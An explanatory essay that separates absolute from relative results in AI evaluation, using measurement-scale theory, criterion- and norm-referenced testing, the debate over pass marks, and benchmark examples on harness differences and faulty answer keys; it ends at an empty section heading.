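# Absolute and Relative Results in AI Evaluation

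## What it means for a result to be absolute or relative

An evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a test used to judge what the system can do or how it behaves. The *system* may be a language model alone, or a model plus the tools and software that turn it into a product. Evaluators give it *test items*, which are single questions or tasks, each with a rule for marking the response. A *benchmark* is a fixed collection of items with one scoring method, and the *score* is the number that method produces, usually the share of items the system got right. The *harness* is the setup used to run the system, and consists of the software, prompts, tools, and limits on time or computation. Changing the harness can change the score, so "model A's score" is shorthand for its score in a particular harness.

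Some results are levels ("it solves 60% of these tasks", "it is below the danger threshold") and others are comparisons ("it beats model B", "it is no riskier than what is already on the market"). People tend to call levels absolute and comparisons relative, but official guidance does not yet help much with what either word implies. NIST, the US standards institute, invited comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* until the end of March 2026, and that document describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, excludes the interpretation of results from its scope. Two older fields, measurement theory and educational testing, offer more help.

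The two words run four questions together:

1. What fixes the number's unit and its zero?
2. What does a reader hold the number against to make sense of it: other test-takers, a described body of tasks, or an earlier result?
3. Does the claim state a level for one system, or an order or a difference between systems?
4. Does a fixed threshold decide what happens next, or does a comparator?

The answers vary independently. A result can be as absolute as you like on one question and thoroughly relative on another.

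### Unit and zero

The usual vocabulary for scales comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had spent seven years considering whether anyone can measure a sensation such as loudness, and its members were still about as divided as when they started. Stevens (1946) replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in what changes to the numbers leave the scale as good as it was.

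On an *ordinal* scale, only the order of the numbers carries information, so any change that keeps the order is harmless. Mineralogists rank minerals by hardness, for example, and could replace the numbers 1, 2, 3 with 1, 10, 500. On an *interval* scale, equal differences also stand for equal amounts, so the only harmless changes are a new unit and a new zero, written x′ = ax + b (with a positive). A *ratio* scale also has a true zero, so only the unit can change, as in converting inches to feet, and the formula becomes x′ = ax.

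Celsius is an interval scale, so ratios of temperature differences are meaningful, but ratios of the temperatures themselves are not. The step from 10 to 20 °C is twice the step from 20 to 25 °C, and it is also twice as large in Fahrenheit (18 degrees against 9). The ratio of 20 °C to 10 °C is 2, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36. Kelvin starts from the lowest possible temperature, so ratios of temperatures in kelvin are meaningful. The same two temperatures are about 293 and 283 kelvin, so a day at 20 °C is 3.5% warmer than a day at 10 °C.

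Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, define a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permitted change of scale. Their example is two days with maximum temperatures of 100 and 110 °F. The ratio is 1.10 in Fahrenheit but 1.15 in Celsius, so "today's maximum is 1.10 times yesterday's" is not meaningful by this definition. Adding "in Fahrenheit" makes the statement meaningful and true, but it then describes the weather relative to an arbitrary choice of units. "Model A stands 10% higher on the index" may well be true only relative to a similarly arbitrary choice of scale.

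Their list of scale types is longer than Stevens's. They add the *difference scale*, on which the unit is fixed and only the zero can move (x′ = x + b), and find an example in data from paired comparisons. They also add the *absolute scale*, which permits no change at all, and give counting as an example. "Stendhal weighed 150" has no clear meaning without a unit, whereas "seven people are in this room" is clear as it stands. Stevens had classified counting as a ratio scale, and ratios of counts are meaningful under either classification.

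A proportion of two counts, such as 60 of 100 items right, has no unit or zero point that someone had to choose, so it is fully absolute in this technical sense. It is more absolute than a temperature on what Stevens calls "the so-called Absolute Scale", because the size of a kelvin is a human choice.

A score of 60 can be a plain count of right answers, but most arithmetic on that number stops being meaningful when it is used to measure ability in the subject. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a 1959 table by Stevens that lists counts among the ratio scales and raw scores among the ordinal ones. In his 1946 paper, Stevens had already described intelligence scales as ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales, and he thought it unnecessary to define zero intelligence. Ranking people doesn't require a zero, but calling one person "twice as intelligent" as another is meaningless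 without one.

### Norms, criteria and earlier results

A reader can understand a score's unit and still not know whether a score of 60 is good. The names for the two usual ways of deciding come from Robert Glaser, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh. ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), a retrospective by the testing specialist James Popham, traces the distinction to Glaser's career. In the Second World War, Glaser tested trainees for bomber crews by the standard method of the time, comparing each trainee's score with those of earlier trainees, the norm group. This suited a military with limited openings to fill. He later took up programmed instruction, whose practitioners revised their teaching material until practically every student mastered it. Scores then bunched near the top, so a student's rank carried almost no information.

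Glaser's 1963 article, as quoted in *Limited aspects of reality* (Fulcher and Svalberg, 2013), distinguishes criterion-referenced measures, which "depend upon an absolute standard of quality", from norm-referenced measures, which depend on "a relative standard". A *norm-referenced* reading places a score within a population of test-takers, the *reference population*. A *criterion-referenced* reading compares the score with a described body of tasks or some other fixed standard, regardless of who else took the test.

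Popham gives the example of a spelling test that samples from a list of 250 hard words. On a criterion-referenced interpretation, a pupil who gets 90% right has mastered 90% of the list. On a norm-referenced interpretation, the same score may put the pupil at the 98th, 78th or 30th percentile, depending on how the norm group did. Popham objects to the phrase "criterion-referenced test" because the same test supports both interpretations, and only an interpretation can be criterion-referenced or norm-referenced. FairTest's *Criterion- and Standards-Referenced Tests* describes a state that could use one adapted test to report 35% of its students as proficient by its own standards and 60% as above the national average. An AI benchmark score can also be read both ways, since 60% can be the share of a described set of tasks that a model can do, or the score that puts it in fourth place.

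Norm-referenced grades depend only on how students rank against each other. So if the top tenth of a class gets an A, it matters little that one year's paper was too hard, according to guidance from the University of Birmingham. For the same reason, the grades can't be used to tell whether this year's class learned more than last year's.

Test writers must define their tasks more carefully if scores are to be read as criterion-referenced. In *Standards and Criteria*, Glass (1976) quotes a strict definition by Harris and Stewart, under which the tasks must be a sample from a well-defined population of performances, so that the score estimates the proportion of that population at which the student can succeed. A description in words may sound narrow and still be too loose to define such a population. Glass gives the example of telling the spelling "ir" from other combinations of letters. On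 one published reading test, 56% of the second-graders in the norm population picked out "firm" from "form" and "farm", and 88% picked out "girl" from "goal" and "grill". Both items fit the description, but "eight out of ten correct" would mean quite different things on a test of items like "firm" and a test of items like "girl". In AI evaluation, "solves 60% of software tasks" is ambiguous in the same way until someone specifies which tasks.

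Readers can also compare a score with the same test-taker's earlier score, which educators call *ipsative* assessment. It is less clear what counts as "the same" test-taker with AI than with a pupil, because a new version of a model is arguably a new system, and an old version in a new harness is at least in a new situation. A claim of improvement is therefore best treated as another relative result.

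Many people mistakenly take the criterion to be the pass mark. Glass traced how this happened. Glaser had described a continuum of knowledge running from "no proficiency at all to perfect performance", with specific behaviours defining each point. Those behaviours were the standard, though he once slipped into the language of minimum levels in the same article. In his influential 1962 book on teaching objectives, Robert Mager told teachers to state a minimum acceptable performance for each objective, and in 1969 Popham and a colleague conflated Glaser's term with Mager's in a much-cited paper. By 1976, four of the five papers at one conference session on criterion-referenced testing were essentially about cut-off scores.

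Popham's own account is less tidy than Glass's. He finds both senses of "criterion" in Glaser's article and admits that his 1969 paper failed to choose between them. Glass, on the other hand, had asked Glaser, who said he meant the word as test theorists had long used it, for the actual behaviour that a test is supposed to predict. Either way the two agree on the sense worth keeping. The criterion is the domain of tasks, and a pass mark is a line that somebody may or may not draw across it. The language-testing scholar Lyle Bachman, whom Fulcher and Svalberg quote, adds that one can build and use a criterion-referenced test without setting any cut-off score. (Whether anyone can choose a criterion without some norm in mind is a separate dispute.)

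### Level, order or difference

An *absolute claim* is a statement about one system that mentions no other system, such as "it completes this task in 3 of 10 attempts". A *comparative claim* states that one system has more of something than another system or situation, less of it, or the same amount. Comparative claims vary in strength. "A beats B" needs only an ordinal scale, "A's lead over B is as large as B's lead over C" needs an interval scale, and "A has twice as much as B" needs a ratio scale.

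Subtracting one score from another on the same test gives a comparison, but the difference alone doesn't determine the two scores. A lead of 20 items out of 100 could come from scores of 100 and 80 or from 25 and 5. Some procedures produce only comparisons, as when a judge looks at two answers and picks the better one.

Comparing two systems also requires testing them under the same conditions, while reporting a level for one system does not. Suppose A had a search tool and B did not. Each score still accurately records what that system did in its harness, but the difference between the scores combines the effect of the tool with the difference between the systems, and the two scores alone aren't enough to separate them.

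The wording of a claim doesn't reliably show whether it is absolute or relative. "A is at the 95th percentile" and "A is state of the art" are both relative, although they look absolute because each names only one system. Both compare A with an unnamed population, so they can become false when that population changes, even if A stays the same.

### Thresholds and comparators

People usually act on a result, for example by releasing the model, buying it or adding a safeguard. Their rule for acting may compare the result with a *threshold*, which is a level set in advance, or with a comparator's result. *Setting Standards*, a paper on performance standards in education, considers an examiner who has a fixed number of people to certify. Taking the best candidates ensures that the most able are certified, but "does not guarantee the skill level of any of them". A threshold does guarantee a level,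 as far as the test is sound, but it doesn't fix how many people pass, which could be everyone or no one.

An absolute result can be used to make a relative decision, and the reverse is also true. For example, a buyer with absolute results for two systems can pick the one that scored higher. A regulator can take a relative result, such as how much better people do at a dangerous task with a system than without it, and compare that difference to a fixed limit.

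### Sixty and forty right answers

Suppose system A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and system B answers 40 of the same 100 in the same harness. Some conclusions follow from these data alone, and others require additional information.

| Statement | Does it follow? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A answered 60 of these 100 questions correctly | Yes | Nothing |
| A got 1.5 times as many right as B | Yes | Nothing |
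| A would answer about 60% of questions of this kind | Not yet | A described body of questions, of which these are a fair sample |
| A is more able than B in this subject | Not yet | Evidence that the questions reflect one ability, or an agreed mix of several |
| A is as far ahead of B in ability as a system with 80 right is ahead of A | No | An interval scale of ability |
| A is 1.5 times as able as B | No | A ratio scale of ability, with a true zero |
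| A is a strong system | No | A norm or a criterion |
| A is good enough to use | No | A threshold |

The claim about right answers is sound because a count has a fixed unit and a fixed zero. But the ratio depends on whether we count right answers or errors. If A scored 90 out of 100 and B scored 80, A would have 1.125 times as many right answers as B, while B would have twice as many errors as A.

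Scores of 60 and 40 on a 100-question test do not show that system A is 1.5 times as able as system B, because the ratio depends on which questions the test includes. If we remove 30 easy questions that both systems got right, the scores fall to 30 and 10 out of 70, and the ratio rises to 3. If we instead add 100 easy questions that both get right, the scores become 160 and 140 out of 200, and the ratio falls to 1.14. Neither system has changed, so the ratio of scores can't be the ratio of abilities. That would require a score of zero to mean no ability, but it means only that the questions were too hard for the system.

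Even the ranking of A above B can depend on the mix of questions. Suppose the 100 questions are half programming and half law. A gets all 50 programming questions and 10 of the law questions right, while B gets 10 in programming and 30 in law. At the same rates of success, on a test with 20 programming questions and 80 in law, A would score 36 and B would score 52. It would still be true that A did better on the first test, but "A is more able" is a claim about what test theorists call a *construct*, a general attribute that nobody can observe directly and that people try to measure through items that depend on it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a system that "passed 430 of 500 questions" and warns that reading this as strong reasoning ability is a larger leap than expecting similar results on more questions drawn the same way. More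 questions and tighter error bars do not help justify the larger leap.

Whether 60 is a good score depends on what the reader compares it with. If the questions fairly represent what a junior technician must know, A knows about 60% of it. A can also be near the bottom of the field, if 35 of the 40 other systems that took the test scored above 60.

A threshold of 50 admits A and excludes B, one of 70 excludes both, and one of 30 admits both. A rule of "take the better one" picks A in all three cases, including at 70, where neither is fit for use.

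### Depending on a unit and depending on other systems

A table's length can be given as 100 centimetres or about 39.4 inches, and *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) calls the two "equally legitimate". The number depends on the unit but not on any other table. "Longer than nine tenths of the tables in the shop" has no unit, and whether it is true depends on the other tables.

A measurement in units still involves a comparison with another object. Suppes and Zinnes explain what a chemist means by "this sample weighs 1.679 grams". The chemist has compared the sample with a gram weight, whose maker certified it against a platinum-iridium kilogram kept near Paris. That kilogram is an *anchor*, a fixed point from outside the data that sets the scale, so the samples on other chemists' balances have no bearing on the result. With a reference population, by contrast, the number gets its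 meaning from the other things under test.

This suggests checking any reported result by adding another system to the comparison, or removing one, and seeing whether the first system's number changes. A's score of 60 out of 100 does not change. Neither does a Celsius reading when someone measures another day's temperature, even though the scale's zero is arbitrary. A rank or a percentile can change. So can a win rate against rival systems, even though it is a proportion of counts with no arbitrary unit or zero. A different set of rivals can turn a win rate of 60% into 30%.

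## Arguments that every evaluation is a comparison

Some people doubt that a score such as 60 out of 100 means anything until somebody compares it with another score. Glass ended his paper on pass marks by asking "Is all meaningful evaluation comparative?" He thought education has virtually no absolute standards of value, so evaluators should replace "good" and "bad" with "better" and "worse". Others could reach a similar conclusion from the nature of units, from the way people choose standards, or from the decisions that evaluations serve. These arguments rest on different premises, some much better than others.

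### Measuring means comparing with a standard

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2004) introduces a book on the Turing Test by explaining how to tell whether something is a metre long. You compare it with an object that people have agreed to treat as a metre long, and if you can't tell the two apart in length, it is a metre long. To find out whether something is intelligent, he continues, you could likewise compare it with something you already take to be intelligent. Shieber doesn't conclude that all evaluation is relative, but someone could build that argument on his example:

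1. To measure something is to compare it with a standard.
2. Whatever comes out of a comparison is relative.
3. So every measurement is relative.

Measurement in units works by comparison with a standard, as with the chemist's gram weight, but the argument uses "relative" in two senses. A table's length in metres is relative to the metre, but that doesn't make it relative to the other things people measure. The standard is separate from those things. For much of its history the metre was the length of a particular metal bar, and since 1983 it has been the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second.

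An engine's horsepower doesn't depend on how strong horses are now, although a unit named after a population seems like a better case for the argument. James Watt wanted to tell customers how his steam engines compared with the horses they would replace, so he settled on 33,000 foot-pounds of work per minute as the output of one horse. If every horse became twice as strong tomorrow, a 100-horsepower engine would still produce 100 horsepower.

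It was hard to find a standard for temperature at all. If you mark a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer so that they agree at two fixed points, they will disagree in between, because the two liquids expand differently. You can't check either against the true temperature, because you would need a thermometer to measure it. Lord Kelvin addressed this problem in the nineteenth century by defining temperature through the theory of heat engines, which doesn't depend on any particular liquid. AI evaluators have no comparable theory of ability, so a reading on one of their scales may depend heavily on which test they picked. This is a good reason to distrust a scale, but it doesn't mean the readings are only rankings.

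A standard need not be another test-taker, as the metre shows, but in some AI evaluations it is. In the Turing Test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine without knowing which is which. The machine passes if, over many rounds, the interrogator picks it out no more often than chance. The standard is therefore a person taking the same test, and a second person does the judging. Shieber reports an objection from Hayes and Ford that judges' abilities change. They say people can now easily unmask programs like Eliza, an early chatbot, that would have been convincing 25 years earlier. An unchanged machine could therefore pass in one decade and fail in the next.

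In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, the AI researcher Pei Wang (2022) makes the related claim that comparison is more fundamental than measurement. If you can measure a property, you can compare any two things that have it, but the reverse isn't true. There may be no natural unit, or the order may be *partial*, leaving some pairs unranked. Wang expects a partial order even among versions of his own reasoning system, NARS, because which version does better can depend on the environment and the tasks. He suggests defining a system's "IQ" as the percentage of systems compared with it that are less intelligent. He accepts that this number would have only temporary value, since the set of comparable systems keeps changing.

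Wang is right that ranking requires less than measuring, and where a property has no unit, as may well be the case for intelligence, a comparative result may be the only one available. But comparison is "more fundamental" only in the sense that it is possible without measurement. It doesn't follow that every measurement compares the things measured with each other.

### The norm behind the criterion

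Criterion-referenced scores are supposed to be free of norms. A sceptic can answer that a criterion is a norm in another form, because whoever sets it decides how much to require based on what test-takers can usually do. For example, no school requires its pupils to run a mile in three minutes, because no pupil could.

It is hard to set a sensible criterion without knowing how people perform. Glass cites a New Jersey assessment in which seventh-graders averaged 86% on sums laid out vertically and 46% on sums laid out horizontally. Someone who set a pass mark for "addition" without knowing this could demand very little or far too much.

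Some standards are plainly based on how other students perform. California introduced an examination that let students over 16 leave high school with a certificate, and set the pass mark at the 50th percentile of graduating seniors. Arizona required its seniors to reach a reading level of "9.0 grade-equivalent units", which is the median score of ninth-graders in September, though it sounds like a description of what a student can read. Glass calls both cases pure norm-referencing and says they should embarrass people who had promoted criterion-referenced tests by attacking norm-referenced ones.

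Still, people can know the norm without adopting it as their standard. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress once asked nine judges what share of the nation's pupils would "realistically" have to answer each exercise correctly for the judges to be satisfied. For about half of the exercises, the judges wanted more than 80% of pupils to succeed, and their targets were generally higher than the actual success rates. Shepard makes the more general point in *Standard Setting Issues and Methods* that judges who set a standard from a test's content, without using performance data, can state what should be the case rather than what is.

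The sceptic also assumes that a criterion taken from a norm remains a norm, but this confuses a standard's origin with its meaning. Suppose the median senior in California gets 62 questions right in the first year. The state could fix the pass mark at 62 and keep the same test. A later candidate would then need 62 right answers regardless of how anyone else did, and everybody could pass. Or the state could recompute the median every year, so that a candidate who got 62 right might pass in a weak year and fail in a strong one. Both rules have the same origin, but only the second is norm-referenced after the first year.

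The origin does matter for whether the standard is any good. If the only reason for choosing 62 is that the median senior managed it, passing shows that a candidate did at least as well as that senior. It gives no reason to think that 62 is enough for a job or a college course. Arizona has a further problem because its unit is defined by a population. If the test's publisher tested a new sample of ninth-graders and updated its tables, the same right answers could convert to a different grade, so keeping the pass mark at 9.0 wouldn't keep the standard fixed.

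### Pass marks and arbitrariness

Glass's own argument is about the pass mark itself, wherever it came from. It goes roughly like this:

1. To call a performance good enough, someone has to draw a line between enough and not enough.
2. Every known way of drawing the line is arbitrary or rests on arbitrary premises.
3. An arbitrary line can't support a judgement that a performance is good or bad.
4. People can judge a rise in performance as good, or a fall as bad, without drawing a line.
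5. So only changes in performance can be sensibly interpreted.

The method that William Angoff described in 1971 is a simple example of what Glass was attacking. Each judge imagines a candidate who is only just acceptable and estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The pass mark is the sum of the probabilities. In an example from Shepard, a judge who gives the borderline candidate an 80% chance on each of ten questions sets the pass mark at 8. A judge who imagines a weaker candidate, with a 60% chance on each, would set it at 6. Shepard thinks that discussion and training can bring judges closer together, but that nothing can remove the subjectivity from deciding whom to imagine.

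One of Glass's two objections was that judges can't make these estimates consistently. His main evidence was a 1976 experiment by Andrews and Hecht on two related methods. In Ebel's method, judges sort the questions by relevance and difficulty and estimate what percentage of each group a barely passing candidate should get right. (Glass considered Angoff's method essentially equivalent, without the sorting.) In Nedelsky's method, judges cross out the wrong answers that a barely passing candidate should be able to reject, and assume that the candidate guesses among the rest. If two of four answers remain, the question adds 1/2 to the pass mark. Eight judges applied both methods to a 180-question professional certification exam. The pass mark was 69% of the questions with Ebel's method and 46% with Nedelsky's.

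Glass estimated that about 7% of candidates would pass by Ebel's standard and 63% by Nedelsky's, assuming that scores were roughly normally distributed with a mean of 90 right answers and a standard deviation of 22.5.

The enormous gap isn't all due to inconsistent judges. On a four-answer question, Nedelsky's method allows only four estimates of the borderline student's chance of answering correctly: 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1. A judge who thinks the chance is 80% must choose between 50% and 100%. Shepard makes this criticism and reports that studies have consistently found that Nedelsky's method gives lower pass marks than other methods based on test content. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the choice of method matters, but weaker evidence that judges who all used Angoff's method would disagree widely.

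Glass's other objection was that the borderline candidate is a fiction, because there is no smallest amount of skill with which a person can function. Whatever typing speed you name as the minimum for a secretary, people will find a slower secretary with a job. He compared minimal competence to the "minimal lethal dose" in toxicology, a dose supposedly just sufficient to kill all or most animals of a species, while slightly smaller doses would kill none. J. W. Trevan rejected that idea in 1927 and proposed using the dose that kills half of the animals. This measure describes a single poison without comparing it to others, and it needs no sharp line between harmless and lethal. Glass's analogy counts against minimal competence, but it also shows that a field can give up a threshold that doesn't exist and keep its absolute measurements.

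More mathematical methods only move the arbitrary choice somewhere else, according to Glass. One of them picks the pass mark that minimises

(α × wrongly failed + β × wrongly passed) / correctly classified,

where the three terms are proportions of candidates, and α and β are the costs of the two kinds of error. The answer depends on α and β, and someone has to decide how bad it is to fail a student who would have succeeded.

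Another method looks for the level of mastery that produces the best results later. James Block tried this with 91 eighth-graders, teaching groups of them matrix algebra until they could answer 65%, 75%, 85% or 95% of the questions on a test. By his reading, the 95% group learned the most, while the 85% group had the best attitude to algebra. To get a single pass mark from these results, Block would have had to decide how much attitude is worth in units of achievement. (Glass also doubted that attitude really peaked at 85%.)

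Glass's critics mostly conceded that pass marks depend on judgement. Shepard lists Block among those who granted this. Popham argued that a judgement can be reasonable and defensible without being capricious, so the debate was partly about two meanings of "arbitrary". Popham, Scriven and Hambleton also replied that flawed standards may be better than none. If somebody is going to pass or fail people anyway, a decent test with an arbitrary pass mark should lead to better decisions than no test. Popham and Scriven replied in the same journal issue as Glass. In *Cut scores and democracy*, Dorn reads them as justifying arbitrary pass marks by their use in improving education, though he wonders whether this is fair to them.

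Glass had already heard the "better than none" reply from Scriven in conversation, and he disagreed, citing a Florida school district that placed about 10% of its pupils in special classes under the rule "IQ below 75". In 1975 the district switched to a definition that combined several cut-offs. So few pupils met all of them that the special classes emptied and their pupils moved to regular classrooms, whose teachers weren't prepared. After a chaotic month, the administration went back to the old rule. Glass would have lowered the share to 7% or 8% and watched what happened. The story is a good argument for changing a cut-off gradually, but a less convincing one against having cut-offs, since the rule that restored order was also an arbitrary cut-off.

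Shepard's verdict seems about right. Careful judgement doesn't refute Glass, because a pass mark still divides a continuum, and people just above it are practically indistinguishable from those just below. But a good test can validly separate people well above the line from those well below it. And "better than none" has to be shown in each case, with evidence that people would make pass-fail decisions without the test and that the benefits outweigh the errors. She thinks a cut-off may be unavoidable when an institution has to certify individuals, but there are better ways to evaluate a school or a teaching programme.

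Every pass mark involves a judgement, but that doesn't mean it can't support any conclusion. Relying on change also requires a judgement, as Glass admitted, because someone still has to decide how much improvement is enough or how many points of decline to tolerate. He still thought relying on change was worthwhile, because people agree more readily that a rise is good than that a particular level is good.

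The argument also doesn't apply to most absolute claims, because you can estimate how much of a domain someone knows without setting a pass mark. Glass warned that his objections applied to cut-off scores, not to tests that sample from a defined domain.

### Evaluation as a choice between options

A more practical argument for comparison is that evaluations serve decisions, and every decision is a choice between options. To choose well, you need to know which option is better, not how good the best one is in absolute terms, so an evaluator only needs to provide a comparative result. Glass's preferences are consistent with this argument. He found judgements based on comparative evidence "cogent and fair", and thought that absolute evaluations such as school accreditation had been capricious and authoritarian.

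The argument assumes that the options in a decision are the things under test, but often they aren't. Shepard describes a teacher who uses a test to decide whether a pupil should move on to new material, review the old material or get extra tutoring. The teacher has three options but only one pupil, and needs to know what that pupil can do. Knowing that other pupils did worse doesn't help. Similarly, a company deciding whether to release or delay an AI model has two options but only one model, and a result about that model alone may be enough to decide.

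The argument is more convincing when the options are the things being tested, but it is weaker if all of them are bad. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two programs that look for tumours in scans. Program A misses 30 tumours in 100, and program B misses 40. A is better than B, but if the hospital's radiologists miss only 10, the hospital shouldn't replace them with either program.

A defender of comparison can fairly reply that keeping the radiologists was always an option, and that the evaluator forgot to include it. Once the radiologists are included, they win the comparison without anyone needing an absolute standard.

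Now suppose the radiologists have left, and the only options are A, B and not reading the scans at all. All three are unacceptable, but A is the least bad. The hospital may have to use A tonight, and it needs only a ranking to decide that. But it can't judge from a ranking how urgently it should look for something better. A would come first whether it missed 30 tumours in 100 or only 1, and the case for spending money on a search is far stronger if it misses 30. The defender can add "keep looking" to the list of options, but the hospital can't judge the value of that option without knowing how much better than A a system could be, which depends on A's own error rate. So decisions do need comparisons, but a ranking of the available options isn't always enough, particularly when someone could find another option.

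Prizes raise the same issue, since a prize for the best entry has a winner even if every entry is poor. Cohn's overview of AI competitions in *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems* describes five principles that Shieber proposed in 2016 for prizes meant to encourage progress on a problem. One is "absoluteness of criteria", which means that being the best entrant isn't enough to win. Another is that organisers should give the award only when someone has earned it, rather than automatically every year. Shieber also wanted the goal to be reasonable, meaning beyond the current state of the art but not impossibly so. Choosing such a goal requires a comparison with existing systems, but organisers can then judge whether an entry has reached it without comparing it with other systems.

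A 2016 competition based on the Winograd Schema Challenge shows how an absolute criterion can work. The challenge tests whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators. The competition had a preliminary round of simpler pronoun problems, and no system did well enough to reach the second round, although a purely relative rule would have sent the best of them through.

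The designers of the challenge wanted to prevent systems from succeeding by using statistics from large bodies of text, but language models trained on such text soon reached about 90% on one set of the problems. Researchers who reviewed the results called for new and more probing tests. An absolute criterion protects against rewarding the best of a weak field, but it doesn't guarantee that the test measures what its designers intended.

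### Why AI systems make a poor norm group

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues in the opposite direction, that AI evaluators should rely less on comparisons with other test-takers. Norm-referenced scores, such as percentiles, compare a test-taker with a population, and they stay informative only if that population is reasonably stable. Human test-takers form such a population, at least roughly, but Burden doubts that AI systems do, because leading models are so expensive to train that only a few exist at each scale, and developers keep moving to larger ones. Researchers also don't know whether training the same architecture twice on the same data produces similar systems, or how fine-tuning affects that similarity.

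The same problem affects the test questions. In human testing, a question counts as difficult if many people get it wrong. Burden points out that with a small and constantly changing set of AI systems, a question's measured difficulty may change too often to be useful. He concludes that unless a stable population of systems emerges, evaluators should move towards criterion-referenced measures.

There are more models now than when Burden wrote, but that alone doesn't resolve his objection. Ten versions of one model aren't ten independent members of a population, and beating 90% of last year's systems is a poor guide to how a model ranks among this year's.

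Burden explains why using people as the norm group can mislead, though it might get around the problem because people are numerous and change slowly. The example is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete patterns of symbols. Psychologists use it to measure *fluid intelligence*, roughly the ability to deal with new problems. Programs have outperformed most people on it since the 1990s, but their designers had done much of the work by encoding the patterns for them. Researchers found the link between the score and fluid intelligence in humans. A program at the 95th human percentile has done better on the test than 95% of people, but that rank alone is no evidence that it could handle a different kind of problem.

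Burden's argument works against percentiles and other scores that depend on a population, but not against every comparative claim. "A solved more of these tasks than B" compares two systems without reference to a population, and it stays true however many models come out later. He also classes ordinary benchmarking as norm-referenced, which is a fair description of how people read leaderboards but not of the raw scores.

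Burden admits that criterion-referenced measures are harder to build, because the evaluator must understand a property well enough to say what having a given amount of it means. Scales that rate tasks by their demands are one attempt at this. Wang also starts from a changing set of systems, but he prefers a temporary rank to any fixed set of problems, however well designed. They disagree largely about whether anyone can define the criterion. Defining it is easy for a list of 250 spelling words, but researchers still don't agree on a definition of intelligence, so a rank may be the best they can do for now.

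## Scores and rankings on a fixed test

A benchmark score stays the same when other systems join the comparison, but it changes with the items, the harness and the answer key. The quantity that a score is meant to estimate, its *estimand*, is

θ(s, h, D, k) = the average, over items drawn from D, of the probability that system s, run in harness h, gives a response that answer key k marks as correct.

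The test samples its items from a larger body of questions or tasks, whose distribution is D. The reported score p is the share of the n test items that the system got right. If the items are independent draws from D, the score's standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 80% on 1,000 items, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 77.5% to 82.5%.

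This interval covers only chance variation, mainly from which items ended up on the test. It doesn't cover changes to D, h or k, because each change produces a different θ. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), cited in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026), argue that benchmark results alone measure at best a model's performance on a particular dataset and problem, and that any stronger claim needs further assumptions.

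A score is an absolute claim that holds only under certain conditions, like a boiling point. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level and at about 93 °C at 2,000 metres. Both readings are correct, and neither compares water with another liquid, but "water boils at 93 °C" is misleading without the altitude.

### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026 the organisation behind it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the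 model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

(These percentages aren't plain success rates, because the benchmark also takes into account how many actions a player needs compared with people.)

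The best score is 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI let it retain its reasoning and condense its conversations.

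Both of Astra's scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter harness to find out how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. A buyer who will use Astra with those features has more reason to care about the Provider Adapter score.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can be misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did the same. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which reduces its lead from 92 points to 55. If the two models had been closer, the mistake could have put the wrong one ahead.

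A shared harness makes a comparison fairer, but the result still depends on which harness the evaluator chose. If one model relies on retained reasoning more than another does, a minimal interface lowers its score more. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions to report when describing the tested system, including how the evaluator accessed the model, the model's settings, any tools, the limits on tokens or queries and, where relevant, the hardware. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether two scores are comparable.

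### When the answer key is wrong

Many programming benchmarks grade programs with automated tests instead of a written answer key. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, and the tests for 50 of them reject every correct program, perhaps because they require a function name that the instructions never mention. No system can then score above 95% by solving the tasks as described. If the faulty tasks are otherwise typical, a system that can solve 80% of the tasks will score 76%, and one that can solve 77% will score about 73%.

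The fault multiplies both scores by 0.95, so each is now about 4 points too low. The difference between them has shrunk only slightly, from 3 points to 2.85, and the ranking is unchanged.

The ranking stays correct here only because the fault affects both systems in the same proportion. If the 50 faulty tests instead rejected only programs written in a certain style, and only the better system wrote in that style, its score would drop to 76% while the other's stayed at 77%, and the ranking would be wrong. Any faulty key can make the scores wrong, but it can make the ranking wrong only if it affects the systems differently.

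### Do rankings carry over better than levels?

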